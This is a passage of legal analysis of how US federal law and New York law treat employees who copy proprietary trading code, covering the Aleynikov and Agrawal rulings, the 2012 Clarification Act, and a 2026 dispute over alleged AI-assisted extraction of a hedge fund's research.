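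The dissent in *Van Buren* is closer to how trading firms see the matter. Citadel let Pu open its signal data only to do his job, and its agreement with him said so. But under *Van Buren*, a limit on purpose no longer makes access unauthorized. Because Pu was allowed to open the folder, copying its contents to a private drive would not count as exceeding his access, even though Citadel forbade it.

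Gao's alleged viewing is harder to classify under the CFAA, because Two Sigma said he had no right to see some of the models. If the fund's systems let him open the files anyway, a court would have to decide whether a written rule alone made his access unauthorized. The Supreme Court expressly left open whether only technical barriers determine if access is authorized, or whether contracts and workplace policies can too. The CFAA still covers an insider who uses a colleague's password to open a folder the firm has closed to him.

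Prosecutors have to rely on laws other than those against breaking into computers when an employee takes files they were allowed to open. Trade-secret law fits better because it deals directly with unauthorised copying and the reason for it. But it also requires prosecutors to prove that the material was secret, which a computer break-in case usually doesn't.

### Cubist and the AI coding tools

A dispute that became public in November 2026 tests the boundary between reading code and taking it. Cubist, the quantitative trading arm of the hedge fund Point72, accuses Xin Jin, a former research lead, of using AI coding tools to steal its source code for use at a competitor. Jin denies it. A Connecticut state court had not ruled on the competing claims when Hedgeweek published *Point72 quant claims $30m withheld amid AI code theft dispute* on November 12.

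Jin joined Cubist in 2019, on a team that trades several kinds of asset using statistical relationships between prices. On September 16, 2026, he told Point72 that he had accepted a job at a rival firm, and Cubist dismissed him two days later. Cubist says he made 4,117 queries in 2,416 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI Codex between February and May. Both tools can read large amounts of code, explain it and write new code from it. Cubist alleges that some prompts were meant to gather colleagues' confidential research into portable documents.

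Jin says this was his job. *The cautionary tale of the hedge fund quant and the $30m* (Butcher, 2026) quotes papers filed on November 11, in which his side described his duties as monitoring and improving models, combining existing ones and coming up with new research. He says he had to understand every model his team used or was developing. He also denies having "exfiltrated" any of the AI output, that is, taken it out of the firm.

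That denial matters more than the number of queries. If the summaries stayed on Cubist's systems, Jin did not take them in the sense used here, even if he made them with a new job in mind. His case would be closer to that of Sazonov, who allegedly prepared files but never sent them. If Jin moved the summaries to a private account or device without permission, they would count as taken even if they copied none of the original code verbatim, since a clear description of a trading model can be worth more to a competitor than the program itself.

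The count of 4,117 queries is hard to interpret, even though it sounds damning. It averages roughly 48 per working day from February to May, with fewer than two per session. Jin says AI agents wrote many of the queries, which is plausible because one instruction to a coding agent can set off a series of further requests. The wording of the prompts would be better evidence. A request for a self-contained guide to every model on another team would be harder to explain as research than a request to find out why a model had started losing money.

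AI tools also make older ways of detecting theft less useful. Goldman could look for a large upload, and Citadel noticed an unusual amount of data. An employee with an AI assistant can ask about one part of a system at a time and put the answers together later. The law firm Quinn Emanuel argues that investigators should therefore ask whether a pattern of separate queries adds up to one extraction. That seems a good way to find suspicious behaviour, but the pattern alone can't prove extraction, because a researcher learning how a team's models fit together would leave much the same one.

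Cubist also points to Jin's repeated deletion of prompt histories and output folders. Jin says he was clearing out useless or made-up AI answers. The deletions are ambiguous because people who use AI tools heavily produce a lot of material that is not worth keeping. Aleynikov, by contrast, admitted erasing his tracks because he knew he had broken the rules.

Both sides have money at stake besides the value of the research. Jin says Cubist owes him $30 million in pay and investments, including more than $20 million in shares he had to buy with his bonuses. He believes Cubist is treating the money as forfeited because it dismissed him for cause. Cubist says his claims have no merit. His contract also bars him from starting the new job until June 2028, about two years after the last of the disputed queries. Some of the research would be out of date by then, which weakens the suggested motive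 but doesn't rule it out.

*Van Buren* would probably not help Cubist much if Jin had permission to open the files, because planning to use them at a competitor would not make his access a computer crime. The forensic review of his devices and accounts, with which he says he has cooperated, is likely to provide more useful evidence. It could show whether any output left the firm and, if the deleted folders can be recovered, whether they held failed answers or accurate summaries of his colleagues' models.

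## Whether code is a stolen good or part of a product in commerce

Federal prosecutors charged Aleynikov and Agrawal under the same two laws, the NSPA and section 1832 of the EEA, and juries in New York convicted both men on both charges. In February 2012 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, reversed Aleynikov's convictions and ordered his acquittal. It published its reasons in April. On August 1, 2013, the same court upheld both of Agrawal's convictions.

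Both appeals depended on the wording of two statutes. The judges had no doubt that both men had behaved dishonestly, and Raggi opened the Agrawal opinion by calling Agrawal a thief, but a federal court can punish only what Congress has made a crime. Where the wording leaves real doubt, the court should choose the reading that favours the defendant, a rule called lenity. Under the NSPA, the judges had to decide whether code was among the "goods, wares, merchandise" that a person can steal and carry across a border. They also had to decide whether the code had the link that section 1832 then required to a product "produced for or placed in" interstate or foreign commerce.

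### Stolen goods and the Elvis Presley records

The NSPA covers moving goods across a state or national border "knowing the same to have been stolen". Congress never defined "goods", so courts use the ordinary meaning, which is personal property of a kind that people buy and sell.

The leading case on the phrase is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dowling v. United States* (1985). Paul Dowling, a collector of Elvis Presley recordings, and a partner had records pressed from studio outtakes, film soundtracks and concert tapes. They shipped thousands at a time from Los Angeles to Baltimore and Miami without paying the songs' copyright owners. Prosecutors argued that the records counted as stolen because the men had no right to use the music on them. They did not accuse the men of stealing the vinyl.

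The Court rejected that argument by six votes to three, relying mainly on the words "the same". The item that crosses the border must be the item that was stolen, so someone must first have physically taken it. A copyright infringer doesn't gain physical control of the copyright, and the owner can still use it. The Court accepted that a stolen item could change on the way, as when a thief prints counterfeit tickets on stolen blanks, and that it could owe most of its value to information. Earlier courts had applied the Act to maps of possible oil deposits and to documents containing secret chemical formulas, but the thieves in those cases had taken the physical maps and documents.

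The Act's history supported the same conclusion. Congress passed it in 1934 as an extension of a 1919 law on stolen cars, because thieves were escaping local police by crossing state lines. Copyright owners had no such problem, since Congress could protect them directly and had set penalties for infringement with some care. The Court also worried that the government's theory would have allowed prosecutors to charge a magazine for printing about 300 words from President Ford's unpublished memoirs, if it sent enough copies to another state.

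These last arguments concern copyright and have little to do with an engineer who copies an employer's secrets, so a later court could have confined *Dowling* to copyright. The Second Circuit acknowledged the difference in a footnote to its Aleynikov opinion, but held that a physical taking was required for other intangible property too. That seems right, because the words "the same" apply to whatever the thief transports. Other appeals courts had already reached this conclusion. In 1991 one upheld the dismissal of a charge against a man accused of taking a computer program, including its source code, from his employer. In 1998 another held that the number codes truckers used to collect money at truck stops were information and not goods.

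### An upload and a backpack

When Aleynikov uploaded Goldman's code to the German server, he took nothing physical from the firm. He later carried parts of the code to Chicago on a laptop and a flash drive, but he had not taken those devices from Goldman. The Second Circuit held that putting intangible property on a physical device afterwards does not make that property a stolen good. The physical form of the records in Dowling had not helped the prosecution either.

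The government also relied on the code's value and on a 1988 amendment to the Act. Before the trial, Judge Cote had accepted that the code was a good partly because it would be valuable to any firm starting or improving a high-frequency business. The appeal judges agreed that code worth stealing is nearly always worth far more than whatever it is stored on, but refused to "stretch or update" the words of the Act for that reason. Prosecutors also argued that Congress's addition of "transmit" and "transfer" in 1988 suggested that it wanted to cover electronic theft. The court replied that Congress had been thinking of electronic transfers of money, which the Act lists separately from goods, so the amendment did not change what "goods" meant.

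Agrawal also argued that he had taken only intangible code. Raggi rejected this because he had carried the code out of the bank on thousands of sheets of paper, which she said made "all the difference". She relied on a 1966 Second Circuit case about thieves who took papers describing how to make certain drugs, photocopied them elsewhere and put the originals back. The court had treated the papers as goods and did not think the copying mattered. It also suggested that the Act would probably not cover someone who memorised a secret formula, carried it across the border "in the recesses of a thievish mind" and then wrote it down.

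Agrawal's case was simpler than the drug case because he made his copies in Société Générale's office, with the bank's equipment and paper. The sheets belonged to the bank when he put them in his backpack. It didn't matter that the code had been intangible until he printed it, or that the paper itself was worth very little.

The distinction follows from the statute's wording, though it is hard to defend on any other ground. Société Générale lost some paper but, like Goldman, still had its code, and neither firm would have cared much about the paper. Raggi accepted that there might be "little to distinguish" the two men morally, but thought that was for Congress to deal with. All three judges agreed about the paper, including Judge Pooler, who dissented on the other charge.

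Agrawal also argued that the bank's code was not a good because goods must be things people ordinarily buy and sell, and there was no market for the code. The Second Circuit had once held that stolen FBI documents were not goods because there was no evidence of a trade in them. Raggi answered that a black market is enough, and that the owner need not plan to sell. The author of the DQS code had told the jury about a financial institution that bought an entire hedge fund to get its trading system. Raggi also thought jurors could see Tower's job offer, a bargain she summed up as "hire me, get the code", as a way of buying the code from Agrawal.

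These rulings leave some doubt about portable drives. In Aleynikov's case, the court expressly declined to decide whether taking a compact disc or thumb drive with code on it would count. An employee who takes the firm's own drive takes something physical from the firm, as Agrawal did. If he copies the files to a drive he bought himself, the firm loses no object, and Raggi's reasoning about who owned the paper suggests that the NSPA would not apply, even though he also leaves with the code.

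### What section 1832 required

Under section 1832, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly took or kept a trade secret without authorisation, that he intended to benefit himself or anyone else other than the owner, and that he intended to harm the owner or knew that he would. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) explains that the owner need not actually be harmed, as long as the defendant was practically certain of causing some disadvantage.

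The remaining element is a link to interstate or foreign commerce, which gives Congress the power to make this kind of theft a federal crime. In 2009 the secret had to be "related to or included in" a product that was "produced for or placed in" such commerce.

The section covered the way Aleynikov copied the code. Its current text, in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, lists downloading and uploading alongside photocopying, as did the version in force when he was charged. His appeal on this count concerned the section's product requirement.

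Both sides in Aleynikov's case agreed that the product was Goldman's trading system. Judge Cote had ruled that Goldman produced it "for" interstate commerce because its whole purpose was trading on markets such as the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ. The Second Circuit thought the rest of the Economic Espionage Act showed this reading was wrong, though it is a natural reading of the words on their own.

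The court began with section 1831, the offence of stealing secrets for a foreign government, which is worded much like section 1832 but does not require a link to a product in commerce. When Congress puts a phrase in one section and leaves it out of another, courts generally assume that the omission was deliberate. The drafting history supported this, because the Senate's original bill did not contain the requirement and the House added it. The judges concluded that the requirement had to limit what section 1832 covers.

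They then read its two halves together. A product "placed in" commerce has already reached the market, while one "produced for" commerce has not yet reached it, such as a prototype. On Judge Cote's reading, the words "placed in" would be unnecessary, since anything a company sells was presumably made for the purpose of engaging in commerce. This argument has a gap, because somebody could write a program for private use and decide years later to sell it. The government's bigger difficulty was that its lawyers could not name a product at the hearing that affected interstate commerce and yet fell outside the section on their reading. Their only example of an excluded secret was a training manual for stockbrokers, which they excluded because a broker is a person, not a product.

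The Act's timing also weakened the government's case. The Supreme Court had confirmed in 1995, the year before Congress passed the Act, that Congress could regulate activities that "substantially affect" interstate commerce. The judges would have expected Congress to use similar language if it had wanted section 1832 to reach that far.

Goldman did not intend to sell or license its system, and its profits depended on nobody else having it. The court therefore held that Goldman had not designed the system to enter commerce "or to make something that does". Even if the statute's wording was ambiguous, the rule of lenity would have led to the same result.

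This meant that the more a trading firm's profits depended on keeping its system to itself, the less likely section 1832 was to protect the system, because the firm was less likely to sell it. A firm that sold its infrastructure, as Pu's first employer did in 2010, would have had a stronger claim to protection for that code than Goldman had for its own. Other firms' sales of such systems would not have helped Goldman, because under section 1832 the court looked at what Goldman itself meant to do. In Agrawal's case, a market for similar code was enough to make his printouts "goods".

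Judge Calabresi concurred, but he found it hard to believe that Congress had meant to exempt someone like Aleynikov. Congress passed the EEA in 1996, after the Supreme Court had decided *Dowling* and another appeals court had held in the 1991 source-code case that the NSPA did not cover a stolen program. A House report on the bill cited the 1991 case. Calabresi voted to reverse because he thought the majority's reading of the text was strong and any ambiguity had to favour the defendant. He hoped Congress would make clear what it meant.

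He was probably right about what Congress wanted, but that is a weak basis for sending someone to prison, since a programmer in 2009 had only the words of the Act to go by. The majority made a similar point at the end of its opinion, writing that Aleynikov should have known he was breaking his promises to Goldman but could not have known that he was offending "this criminal law or this particular sovereign". The State of New York prosecuted him next.

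### How Agrawal's conviction survived

Société Générale had no plans to sell DQS or ADP either. Agrawal therefore had good reason to think the Aleynikov ruling would also overturn his conviction under section 1832, but he lost his appeal by two votes to one.

Agrawal's appeal failed partly because he objected too late. Aleynikov had challenged the charge before his trial. At Agrawal's trial in 2010, nobody disputed the link to commerce, and Judge Rakoff, who presided, later said the defence had made "a calculated strategic call" to concede nearly everything except when Agrawal decided to misuse the code. An appeals court reviews an argument that a defendant failed to raise at trial only for "plain error". Agrawal therefore had to show an obvious error that affected his substantial rights, which usually means the outcome, and that seriously damaged the fairness or reputation of the proceedings.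 The court let him rely on the Aleynikov decision, which came after his trial, but he still had to meet this much harder test.

The other reason was that the two cases identified different products. The judge in Aleynikov's trial had told the jury that the product was Goldman's trading platform. Judge Rakoff had told Agrawal's jury that the link to commerce was sufficient if "the purpose of the computer code was to effectuate securities trades", at least some of them in interstate or foreign commerce. Raggi took this to mean that the products were the securities. Shares and futures traded on national exchanges have clearly reached a market. In her view, the bank's code was "related to" them because it existed only to trade them and would have been worthless without them.

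Raggi did not think it mattered that the bank had not created the securities, since section 1832 did not require the owner of the secret to make the product. She also thought Congress had meant "related to" broadly. A House report on the EEA had mentioned bid estimates and production schedules as secrets the law would protect, and neither becomes part of a product or explains how to make one.

She added that any jury confusion could not have mattered. Even if the jurors had wrongly treated the trading system as the product, they could have connected it to interstate commerce only through the securities it traded. They would therefore have had to accept the valid theory to reach the invalid one.

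Judge Pooler, the only judge to hear both appeals, had joined the Aleynikov opinion. In her dissent from Raggi's opinion, she accused the majority of ignoring that recent decision. In her view, the government had always treated the trading system as the product. It had argued in its first appeal brief that the bank's system was "produced for" commerce, and it argued that the securities were the product only after losing the Aleynikov case. As she read Rakoff's instruction, he had mentioned securities trades to describe what the system did and had never suggested that the securities were the product.

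Raggi replied that the court had to judge the case the jury had heard, whatever the government argued later. This is a fair answer about the briefs but a less convincing one about the trial, because she also acknowledged that prosecutors had made a "virtually identical" closing argument about securities to Aleynikov's jury. The clearest difference between the two trials was that Aleynikov's judge had named the trading platform as the product.

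Pooler's objection to the majority's reading of the law was stronger. The stolen code was part of a system that traded securities issued by other companies, and she thought this connection was too remote. In her view, a secret was "related to" a product if it helped to make it, as a specialised machine does. She cited the words "or to make something that does" in the Aleynikov opinion, which Raggi dismissed as a passing remark that did not bind later judges.

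Pooler also wrote that she could think of no trade secret that the majority's reading would exclude. The Aleynikov court had raised the same objection against the government. The objection is a good one, since almost any business secret has some bearing on something sold in another state. A supermarket's stock-ordering software, for example, relates to the tinned soup on its shelves. Raggi did not try to define the limit, because she considered trading code an easy case.

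### Whether the two rulings agree

Many readers saw the two cases as similar thefts with opposite results. Orrick's *Printing Hard Copies of Stolen Source Code* (2013), a law firm's commentary, described them as involving "almost the same law and facts", and its subtitle presented the printing as the difference between freedom and prison. If printing was the only difference, the law treated the man who used better technology more leniently.

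This fairly describes the NSPA rulings, but it doesn't explain the EEA rulings, because section 1832 covers both uploads and printouts. The EEA rulings differed because of what each trial judge had told the jury about the product, and because Agrawal didn't object until his appeal.

Raggi defended the two decisions by saying that the Aleynikov ruling had rejected one theory of guilt and had never held that taking trading code was lawful. Her argument was logically sound, because a private trading system can fall outside the phrase "placed in" commerce while the shares it trades fall within it. But by that reasoning, Aleynikov's EEA conviction might also have survived if prosecutors and the judge had named the securities as the product. Much of what he took was infrastructure, which is less directly related to choosing shares than a trading strategy is, but the conviction would probably still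 have stood on Raggi's broad reading of "related to".

The rulings are formally consistent, but the later one removed most of the earlier one's practical effect. After August 2013, a prosecutor charging an old theft of trading code could avoid the Aleynikov problem by describing the product differently. Congress probably did not intend guilt to depend on how a prosecutor describes the product.

Orrick was still right about how much the printouts mattered to Agrawal's case. His sentences on the two counts were equal and concurrent, and all three judges upheld the NSPA conviction. Even if one more judge had sided with Pooler on section 1832, Agrawal would have remained guilty of transporting stolen goods. If he had emailed the code to himself instead of printing it, the NSPA conviction would have failed, and his case would have depended on the section 1832 charge, which divided the court.

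### The Clarification Act

Congress acted before Raggi's opinion came out. Jurrens (2013), in a Berkeley law journal, wrote that the Aleynikov decision "shocked Congress into action". Senator Patrick Leahy's bill passed the Senate on November 27, 2012, and the House on December 18, and President Obama signed it on December 28. The U.S. Congress' *Theft of Trade Secrets Clarification Act of 2012* (2012) makes a one-sentence amendment that replaces a dozen words of section 1832.

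| Part of section 1832 | Wording until December 28, 2012 | Wording since then |
|---|---|---|
| How the secret must be connected | "related to or included in" | "related to" |
| What it must be connected to | "a product" | "a product or service" |
| How that product or service must be linked to interstate or foreign commerce | "produced for or placed in" | "used in or intended for use in" |

The change from "produced for" to "used in" matters most because a firm can use a system in interstate commerce without offering it for sale.

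The House debate leaves little doubt that this was the aim. In the Congressional Record (2012), Representative Smith of Texas said the Aleynikov ruling had revealed a "dangerous loophole" in the law. Representative Scott of Virginia explained that the court had found the law did not cover Goldman's code because the code was part of an internal computer system. Representative Jackson Lee of Texas argued that businesses would have less reason to write software for their own use, rather than for sale, if others could steal it.

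The Act therefore reversed the rule that a purely internal system falls outside section 1832, but it did not restore Aleynikov's conviction. The old wording also still governed Agrawal's case, because he took the code before the change and Congress did not make the amendment retroactive. Judge Pooler suspected that the majority had in effect applied the new wording to Agrawal anyway.

People disagreed about whether the Theft of Trade Secrets Clarification Act only clarified the law. Skadden's *Recent Amendment to the Economic Espionage Act* (2013), a law firm's note to clients, said that the Act "clarifies" that the EEA protects internal information. Orrick's *President Obama Signs into Law the Theft of Trade Secrets Clarification Act* (2013) described it as expanding the jurisdiction of the federal courts. Dreyfuss and Lobel (2016), in *Economic Espionage as Reality or Rhetoric*, placed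 the changes to the EEA within a wider rise in investigations, indictments and convictions. They thought the law was coming to treat trade secrecy as a matter of national security.

Pooler argued that the amendment was an expansion because Congress would not have needed to change the wording if the old version already covered these thefts. Calabresi's history suggests that Congress had wanted to cover them since 1996. The new wording probably comes closer to what Congress intended, but it also criminalizes conduct that the old wording, as the court read it, did not cover. Adding "service" also expanded the law, since the old version mentioned only products.

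The Act did not change the secrecy requirement. An engineer who takes a free program that anyone can download has not stolen a trade secret, even if his employer uses it extensively in interstate commerce.

The requirements about the defendant's state of mind also stayed the same, and the Agrawal appeal shows how they apply when someone decides to misuse code only after taking it. Agrawal argued that he had decided to use the printouts for Tower after he took them home. Judge Rakoff told the jury that this was no defence if he formed the intention while he still had the code without permission. Raggi agreed, because section 1832 covers possessing a secret as well as copying it, and Agrawal had kept the pages for some ten months. Rakoff explained that an employer might allow someone to take code home for work, but the permission ends once the employee starts using it for himself.

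Agrawal argued that he had reason to expect the bank's approval because some of his colleagues admitted that they too had taken printouts of code home. This argument didn't help him much, since he had also told the FBI that he was afraid to tell his supervisors.

How much a defendant has to know is still in some dispute. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Department of Justice holds that prosecutors don't have to prove he understood the legal definition of a trade secret. The department points out that companies often keep some security measures from their staff, so an employee may be unable to tell whether information meets every part of the definition. Others read the section as requiring him to know that what he took was a trade secret, not just that it belonged to the firm.

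### A system used only in-house

Suppose a New York firm writes an order book builder for its own traders. It uses the program to trade shares on exchanges whose computers are in New Jersey, and never sells or licenses it. A programmer uploads the source code to a private account, planning to use it at a competitor.

Under the old section 1832, a charge that named the firm's trading system as the product would fail, as it did for Aleynikov, because the firm has not put the system on the market and is not preparing to. If the firm had been about to license the system to others, it would have been "produced for" commerce, and the same upload could have been a crime.

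Prosecutors could instead try naming the shares as the product. An order book builder tracks offers to buy and sell shares, so it is easy to argue that the code relates to them. After the Agrawal decision, a court in New York would probably have accepted this argument for a theft under the old wording. A programmer who objected before trial could still have argued that Agrawal did not settle the question because the court reviewed only for plain error.

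Under the new wording, the firm uses the program in interstate commerce whenever the program helps send an order to New Jersey, and the firm's decision never to sell it no longer matters. If the programmer had taken the code before the system went live, the words "intended for use in" would cover it.

A defence lawyer might still argue that a tool a firm builds for itself isn't a "product", but the argument would be unlikely to succeed. Congress did keep that word, and Skadden summarises the new rule as protecting internal information that relates to products or services used in commerce. But both sides in the Aleynikov case had accepted that a private trading system was a product, and members of the House made clear that they were changing the law because of such a system. Prosecutors could also argue that the shares were the relevant product, or perhaps point to a service the firm provided.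 A similar defence could come up over model weights that an AI company runs only on its own computers.

The programmer might still be innocent for other reasons. If he uploaded the code to finish work for the firm over the weekend and then deleted it, he did not intend to benefit anyone else. If the program was a copy of one that anybody could download, it was not a secret.

Congress did not amend the NSPA in 2012, so the upload is not a stolen good under that law, whether the theft occurred before or after section 1832 changed. If the programmer had printed the code on the firm's paper and taken it home to New Jersey, he could be guilty of transporting stolen goods, provided the jury found the pages were worth at least $5,000.

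## Whether an electronic copy is tangible under New York law

The Manhattan District Attorney charged Aleynikov in New York's state courts on July 31, 2012, less than six months after the Second Circuit ordered his federal acquittal. The new case concerned the same uploads to the German server and lasted until October 2019. Much of the argument was about the word "tangible" in a 1967 state law.

### Two prosecutions for one act

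The US Constitution forbids trying a person twice for the same offence, but the Supreme Court treats a state and the federal government as separate sovereigns with their own laws. A single act can therefore be an offence against each, and an acquittal in one system doesn't prevent a trial in the other.

New York law gives defendants more protection against being prosecuted twice than the Constitution does. Its criminal procedure law generally bars a second prosecution for the same act even if the first was in another jurisdiction. One exception applies when a court there ended the first case because the evidence failed to prove an element that the New York offence does not contain. Justice Ronald Zweibel, who handled the state case before trial, ruled in May 2013 that Aleynikov's prosecution fell within this exception. The federal stolen-property charge had failed because the code was not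 "goods", and the New York offence did not require goods.

Aleynikov faced two counts of unlawful use of secret scientific material, for uploads on June 1 and June 5, 2009. Section 165.07 of the Penal Law prohibits making a "tangible reproduction or representation" of such material by writing, photographing, drawing, or "mechanically or electronically reproducing or recording" it. The defendant must intend to "appropriate" the use of the material for himself or someone else, and must have neither a right to make the copy nor reasonable ground to believe he has one. The offence is a class E felony, New York's lowest felony grade.

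Secret scientific material includes any record of a scientific or technical process, invention or formula that its holder keeps from others and that may give the holder an advantage over competitors. Aleynikov did not dispute that Goldman's code met this definition.

The third count was unlawful duplication of computer related material in the first degree. Prosecutors had to prove that he had copied computer data or a program without any right to do so, and that by copying it he had wrongfully taken more than $2,500 of economic value from the owner. The copy need not be tangible, because the offence covers copying "in any manner". The same phrase appears in the lesser offence for medical records, set out in Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 156.29*.

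### The ruling on the FBI arrest

On June 20, 2014, Zweibel ruled that FBI agent Michael McSwain had unlawfully arrested Aleynikov at Newark airport for violating the NSPA. Courts had already held that the Act applied only to tangible property, so Zweibel thought McSwain had made an unreasonable mistake about the law and had no proper grounds for the arrest. Zweibel excluded the laptop and flash drive that agents had taken from Aleynikov at the airport, along with a statement Aleynikov made when they arrested him. He did not exclude a later statement that Aleynikov made after agents had told him his rights.

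Zweibel also excluded the computers taken from Aleynikov's home. The search was lawful because Aleynikov's wife had consented, but federal prosecutors had wrongly given the computers to the District Attorney after the acquittal.

In March 2015, state prosecutors asked Justice Zweibel to reconsider. The US Supreme Court had recently held, in *Heien v. North Carolina*, that a police officer's reasonable mistake about the law can justify a seizure. In his April 1 decision, Zweibel noted that the prosecutors conceded that McSwain's mistake about the NSPA was not reasonable. They argued instead that McSwain could reasonably have believed Aleynikov had broken the EEA, which no court had yet interpreted on this point. Zweibel replied that McSwain did not know that Act and had added the charge only after the arrest, on the advice of federal prosecutors.

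The ruling seems hard on McSwain, since it is difficult to call an FBI agent's mistake unreasonable when a federal judge later made it too. More than a year after the arrest, with full written arguments from both sides, Judge Cote accepted that the code was a "good" under the same Act.

Prosecutors still had Goldman's records, Aleynikov's second statement and the hard drives that German police had removed from the server. Perhaps partly because of the excluded evidence, they centred their case for a tangible copy on the German server, which Aleynikov had never touched.

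### A split verdict

The trial took place in April 2015 before Justice Daniel Conviser. The jury deliberated for eight days and sent him 23 notes. One juror accused another of tampering with her food. Conviser found the accusation baseless but dismissed both jurors, and Aleynikov agreed to continue with the remaining ten.

One of the jury's notes asked, "Is computer data tangible?" Justice Conviser told the jurors that they had to decide this themselves, but read them three dictionary definitions of "tangible": having physical form, capable of being touched and seen, and capable of being understood by the mind. He later decided that including the third was a mistake, but in an August 2018 opinion he called it harmless because neither side had relied on that meaning in its closing argument.

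The jury found Aleynikov guilty of unlawful use for the June 5 upload, could not agree about June 1, and acquitted him of unlawful duplication. The two verdicts on the June 5 upload are compatible. Unlawful duplication required him to have taken economic value from Goldman, which still had its code and had lost no trading income, while unlawful use depended on what he had intended.

In July 2015 Justice Conviser set aside the guilty verdict. He held that the evidence did not show a tangible copy or an intent to appropriate the code's use. The Appellate Division, the state's intermediate appeals court, restored the verdict in January 2017. On May 3, 2018, all seven judges of the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, upheld that decision.

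### Whether the copy was tangible

Before 1967, stealing the blueprints of a secret process was larceny in New York, but photographing them and leaving them in place was not, because the photographer had taken no property. The legislature created the offence of unlawful use to close this gap, in response to the case of the photocopied drug-company papers. The courts in Aleynikov's case had to decide whether the offence also covers a copy that exists only on a computer.

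Conviser thought an electronic copy was not tangible. Courts assume that every word in a statute adds something, and he could not see what "tangible" added if storage on a computer was enough, since every electronic copy is on some machine. The copying devices that lawmakers knew in 1967, such as photocopiers and fax machines, produced paper. Lawmakers might have had good reasons to require paper, which was then more reliable evidence than an electronic transmission and easier to exploit. Conviser also relied on the Second Circuit, which had described the same upload as the theft of "purely intangible property embodied in a purely intangible format".

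The higher courts thought Conviser had asked the wrong question. Section 165.07 requires a tangible reproduction of the secret, so the copy must be tangible, but the information need not be. Kumar, who wrote Goldman's order book builder, testified at trial that source code, as abstract intellectual property, has no physical form, but that a representation of it is "concrete". A German police officer described removing two 400-gigabyte drives from the server. The Appellate Division added that, under Conviser's reasoning, an employee could walk out of Goldman with the code on a compact disc and be innocent because it was not on paper.

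Aleynikov's lawyers argued that "tangible" meant touchable. Judge Fahey, writing for the Court of Appeals, replied that this test worked no better for ink on paper than for code, and adopted another dictionary definition, "having physical form". Saving a file physically changes the disk, so the saved copy has physical form.

Fahey had more trouble explaining what the word "tangible" added. He wrote that it excludes a copy that someone has only memorised, but he accepted that the statute's list of methods already excludes memorising, so on his reading the word only adds emphasis. Conviser answered in 2018, probably rightly, that lawmakers had no reason to emphasise something so obvious.

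A better explanation is that "tangible" distinguishes a copy that someone can return to from one that soon disappears. Kumar testified that code can be in a computer's working memory during editing without being physically stored. In *People v. Kent*, a 2012 case about child pornography, the Court of Appeals linked the tangibility of a computer image to its permanent storage on a hard drive and the user's ability to open it later. This reading would give "tangible" a purpose without limiting the offence to paper.

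Even without that explanation, the Court of Appeals had the better reading of the section. The word "tangible" describes the reproduction, and the section expressly includes electronic copying. If only paper counted, printing a secret file would be a felony, but copying it onto a disk would be lawful.

After this defeat, Aleynikov's lawyers again argued double jeopardy. They said New York was convicting him on an issue that the Second Circuit had decided in his favour, whether his copy was tangible. In October 2019 the Appellate Division rejected the argument and upheld the conviction, for which Conviser had sentenced him to time served. It reasoned that the Second Circuit had found the code intangible only "at the time of the theft" and had not ruled on the copy stored in Germany.

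That is a generous reading of the federal opinions. As Conviser had pointed out, the Second Circuit's later Agrawal opinion described Aleynikov's code as remaining intangible as it moved to the German server and then to his own computer. But the two offences do differ, because the NSPA charge depended on what Aleynikov took from Goldman, while the crime under New York law was storing the copy.

### Intent to appropriate the use of the code

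The Penal Law's definition of "appropriate" comes from the law of larceny. A person appropriates property by controlling it "permanently or for so extended a period or under such circumstances" as to gain most of its economic value. He also appropriates it by disposing of it for his own or someone else's benefit, but prosecutors did not rely on that part of the definition.

Conviser applied the condition about economic value to the whole phrase, including "permanently". He also thought the value had to come at the owner's expense. On his reading, if Goldman's code was worth $10 million, prosecutors would have to show that Aleynikov meant to take more than $5 million of that value from Goldman for himself or Teza.

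The evidence did not show this. Prosecutors had not put a value on the code Aleynikov took. Teza had not decided how it would trade and did not begin high-frequency trading until the second half of 2010. Kumar estimated that Goldman might rewrite a fifth of its software each year, so the copy would have lost value in the meantime. A senior Goldman witness accepted that Aleynikov might have wanted to study the code to help in his new job. Conviser believed that this was his aim and that he did not want to hurt Goldman.

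Under the higher courts' reading, none of this mattered, because intending to control the property permanently was enough. Aleynikov conceded in his brief that he had meant to keep his copy permanently. The grammar supports the Court of Appeals, despite Conviser's objection that no comma separates "permanently" from the rest of the phrase, because "so extended" and "such circumstances" both need "as to" after them and "permanently" does not.

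The defence also argued that appropriating something means taking it "to the exclusion of others", as a New York court had written in 1900, and that Aleynikov never meant to exclude Goldman from its code. Fahey pointed out that the Penal Law separately defines depriving an owner of property. Section 165.07 also concerns appropriating "the use of" a secret, which two people can have at once. This answer is strong because the legislature created the offence for people who copy a secret and leave the original with its owner. On Conviser's view, the offence would apply only to someone who hoped to take most of the secret's value from the owner.

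Conviser warned in his 2018 opinion that the higher courts had made the offence too broad. He imagined Aleynikov leaving finance and taking a line of Goldman's code to study out of intellectual curiosity. Under the Court of Appeals' reading, Aleynikov would be guilty of a felony even if he did not intend to cause Goldman any financial loss.

The example is a little exaggerated, because a single line might not give Goldman an advantage over competitors and so might not qualify as secret scientific material. An engineer who kept a whole order book builder to study would still have the problem Conviser described. New York's offence is broader than the federal one in section 1832 of the EEA in that it does not require him to have expected harm to the owner.

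### Drives, rented servers, photographs and memory

A file saved on a portable drive is the simplest case. The Appellate Division called a thumb drive "unquestionably tangible", and it should not matter whether the employee bought the drive or took it from the office. Where the drive came from might decide a case under the NSPA, but New York's offence requires only that he make a copy.

Aleynikov's case established that saving the file on a rented server also counts. The court did not require him to own the German machine. Its reasoning probably also covers a file stored with a modern cloud service, because the file would still be on physical drives. But the service may spread the file across several machines and move it without telling the customer, which would make it harder for police to remove the right drives and describe them to a jury.

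An employee who photographs code on an office screen with a phone has made a copy by one of the methods the section names. Fahey thought it would be "absurd" to punish photographs on film but not those on a hard drive, and a phone's memory is no different from a hard drive. Reading the code on the screen is probably not enough, even though the computer briefly holds it in working memory, because the employee has not kept anything he can open later. The Court of Appeals did not decide that point.

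Remembering code, even every line of it, isn't an offence under section 165.07. Writing it down can be, because the section lists writing as a method of copying and a page of notes has physical form. The notes need not match the original word for word, since the section covers a "representation" as well as a reproduction. Agrawal's handwritten notes for Tower would probably have qualified if he wrote them in New York. A programmer who wrote down the code only after moving to Chicago could argue that he made the copy outside New York's jurisdiction.

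### A 1967 law and a 2009 upload

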